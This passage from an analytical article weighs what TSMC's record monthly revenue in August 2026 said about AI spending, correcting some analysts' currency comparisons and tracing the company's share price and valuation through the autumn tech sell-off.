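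Anyone who assumed that September's revenue would match August's would have overestimated the quarter's revenue by 0.2%, so by this measure TSMC's record quarter was not good news to readers of the August report. The shares fell 1.35% on 8 October, but this was again before TSMC published its revenue, and the wider market fell 1%.

### Evidence of continued AI spending

Optimists read TSMC's sales as a sign that AI companies were still spending heavily, despite the summer's doubts. The Asia Business Daily reported this interpretation of July's revenue, and several writers applied it to August's. 박 cites CNBC's view that TSMC was growing because demand for its newest processes exceeded supply. Duprey took the figure to show that growth was "still accelerating". In *台积电8月营收5148亿元台币创新高，扩厂速度空前仍追不上需求*, 董 (2026) saw no seasonal slowdown and expected full-year forecasts to rise.

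The best argument for this reading is that TSMC's revenue comes from chips that customers have already accepted, whereas an AI company can announce a data center and later cancel it. TSMC was also preparing for more orders. 董 quotes Cliff Hou, a senior operations executive at TSMC, as saying in September that the company was building and equipping about 20 factories at once. Even at earlier peaks, it had usually built only four or five at a time. Despite this expansion, TSMC still could not meet demand.

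董's prediction was correct, since TSMC raised its full-year forecast in October. The remark about seasons is weaker evidence. Revenue also rose from July to August in 2025, when TSMC was delivering chips for that year's iPhones, so there was little reason to expect a slowdown in August.

Part of the acceleration Duprey describes is a currency effect. He compares growth of 36.0% in the second quarter with 53.3% in August, both in NT$. In US dollars, growth rose from 33.7% to an estimated 43–45%, an increase of roughly 10 percentage points instead of 17.

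Ben Barringer, head of technology research at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, told CNBC in August that July's growth had exceeded TSMC's full-year forecast of around 40%, and that this showed demand remained strong. But July's 44.7% growth was in NT$, while the forecast was in US dollars. At the average exchange rates for the two quarters, July's revenue grew about 35% in dollars, less than the forecast.

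Barringer also warned against reading too much into one month, because demand for chips can change quickly. The same caution applies to August, because customers had probably ordered most of that month's advanced chips before chip shares fell in the summer. August revenue therefore couldn't show whether AI companies had since reconsidered their spending. Hou's remarks in September were more recent evidence that they had not.

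### Doubts about returns and valuations

The Asia Business Daily reported that investors in general accepted during the summer that AI companies were spending heavily but questioned whether the spending would pay off. It did not attribute this view to any particular analyst. Customers pay TSMC for chips whether or not those chips later earn a profit, but if AI services don't bring in enough money, those customers will eventually have to buy fewer chips.

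August's record revenue is weak evidence that the AI boom is sound. TSMC would report record sales during a profitable expansion, but also during a bubble, until customers began to cut their orders. To tell the two apart, investors need to know what cloud and AI companies earn from their data centers, and TSMC's accounts don't contain that information.

The companies ordering chips know their own sales and probably would not keep ordering if they expected to lose money, so their orders are some evidence of confidence. However, a company may also buy chips because it fears falling behind competitors, and several companies can make the same mistake at once.

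Skeptics also argued that investors had already priced rapid growth into TSMC's shares before August's revenue confirmed it. Raghunath, who was optimistic about TSMC, agreed that the figure confirmed "what most investors already expected".

At NT$2,450, TSMC's shares trade at about 25 times annual profit per share, estimated as four times second-quarter profit, excluding the one-time gain on Vanguard shares. If profit stayed the same, it would take about 25 years to add up to the share price, so the price makes sense only if profit keeps growing or lasts for a very long time.

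TSMC's share price had not risen much faster than its profit. Duprey reports that the ADRs gained 73% in the year to September, while TSMC's operating profit grew 65% in the second quarter, so higher profit can account for most of the gain. Analysts did not generally consider the shares too expensive either, since Raghunath gives a target price of US$552, 27% above the price on 9 September. The shares were vulnerable mainly because investors expected very high profits to continue.

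### TSMC's shares in the autumn

TSMC's shares first recovered from their September fall. Reuters put the company's market value at US$2.1 trillion on 8 October. Allowing for rounding, that is between NT$2,520 and NT$2,645 a share, or 3% to 8% more than on the day of the August report.

A week later, TSMC reported third-quarter net profit of NT$763.06 billion, 3% above the analysts' estimate of NT$740.8 billion compiled by LSEG, and raised its sales forecast for the year. Yet its ADRs fell more than 4% during trading in New York that day, 自由時報 reported. Nvidia, AMD and the memory makers Micron and SanDisk fell too, so investors were selling technology shares in general.

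The market's reaction in October is better evidence than its reaction in September that good results don't always lift the share price. In September TSMC had reported only one month's revenue, but on 15 October investors had the full accounts, a higher forecast and management's comments on demand before trading opened in New York.

The sell-off became much worse in November. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI projects, whether the spending would earn a return, and whether the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow data center construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November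 2026).

The first two worries match the skeptical reading of August's revenue. They also help explain how chip shares could fall while TSMC's sales were still rising. TSMC can sell every chip it makes this year and still lose orders in 2027 or 2028 if its customers run short of money. The sell-off shows that investors became less confident about future profits, but they could be wrong, so it doesn't prove that AI spending is unprofitable.

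TSMC's shares rose 2.24% to NT$2,285 on 10 November, the day the company reported record revenue for October. The rise almost certainly came before the report. 黃 published both the revenue and the closing price at 13:35, as 高 had done in September. The shares had also fallen sharply before that day, so some of the gain was probably a recovery.

US chip shares continued to do badly. The PHLX index lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell again on 4 December, to 24,187 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...*, December 2026), about 8% below its level on 9 September, the day before TSMC reported its August revenue.

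TSMC's shares were at NT$2,285 on 10 November, 6.7% lower than on the day of the August report, although its quarterly profit had risen by about 18% excluding the Vanguard gain. The share price had fallen from about 25 times annual profit to about 19 times, again taking annual profit as four times the latest quarter's. The optimists had been right that AI spending was holding up, but an investor who bought the shares for that reason on 10 September would have lost money by 10 November.
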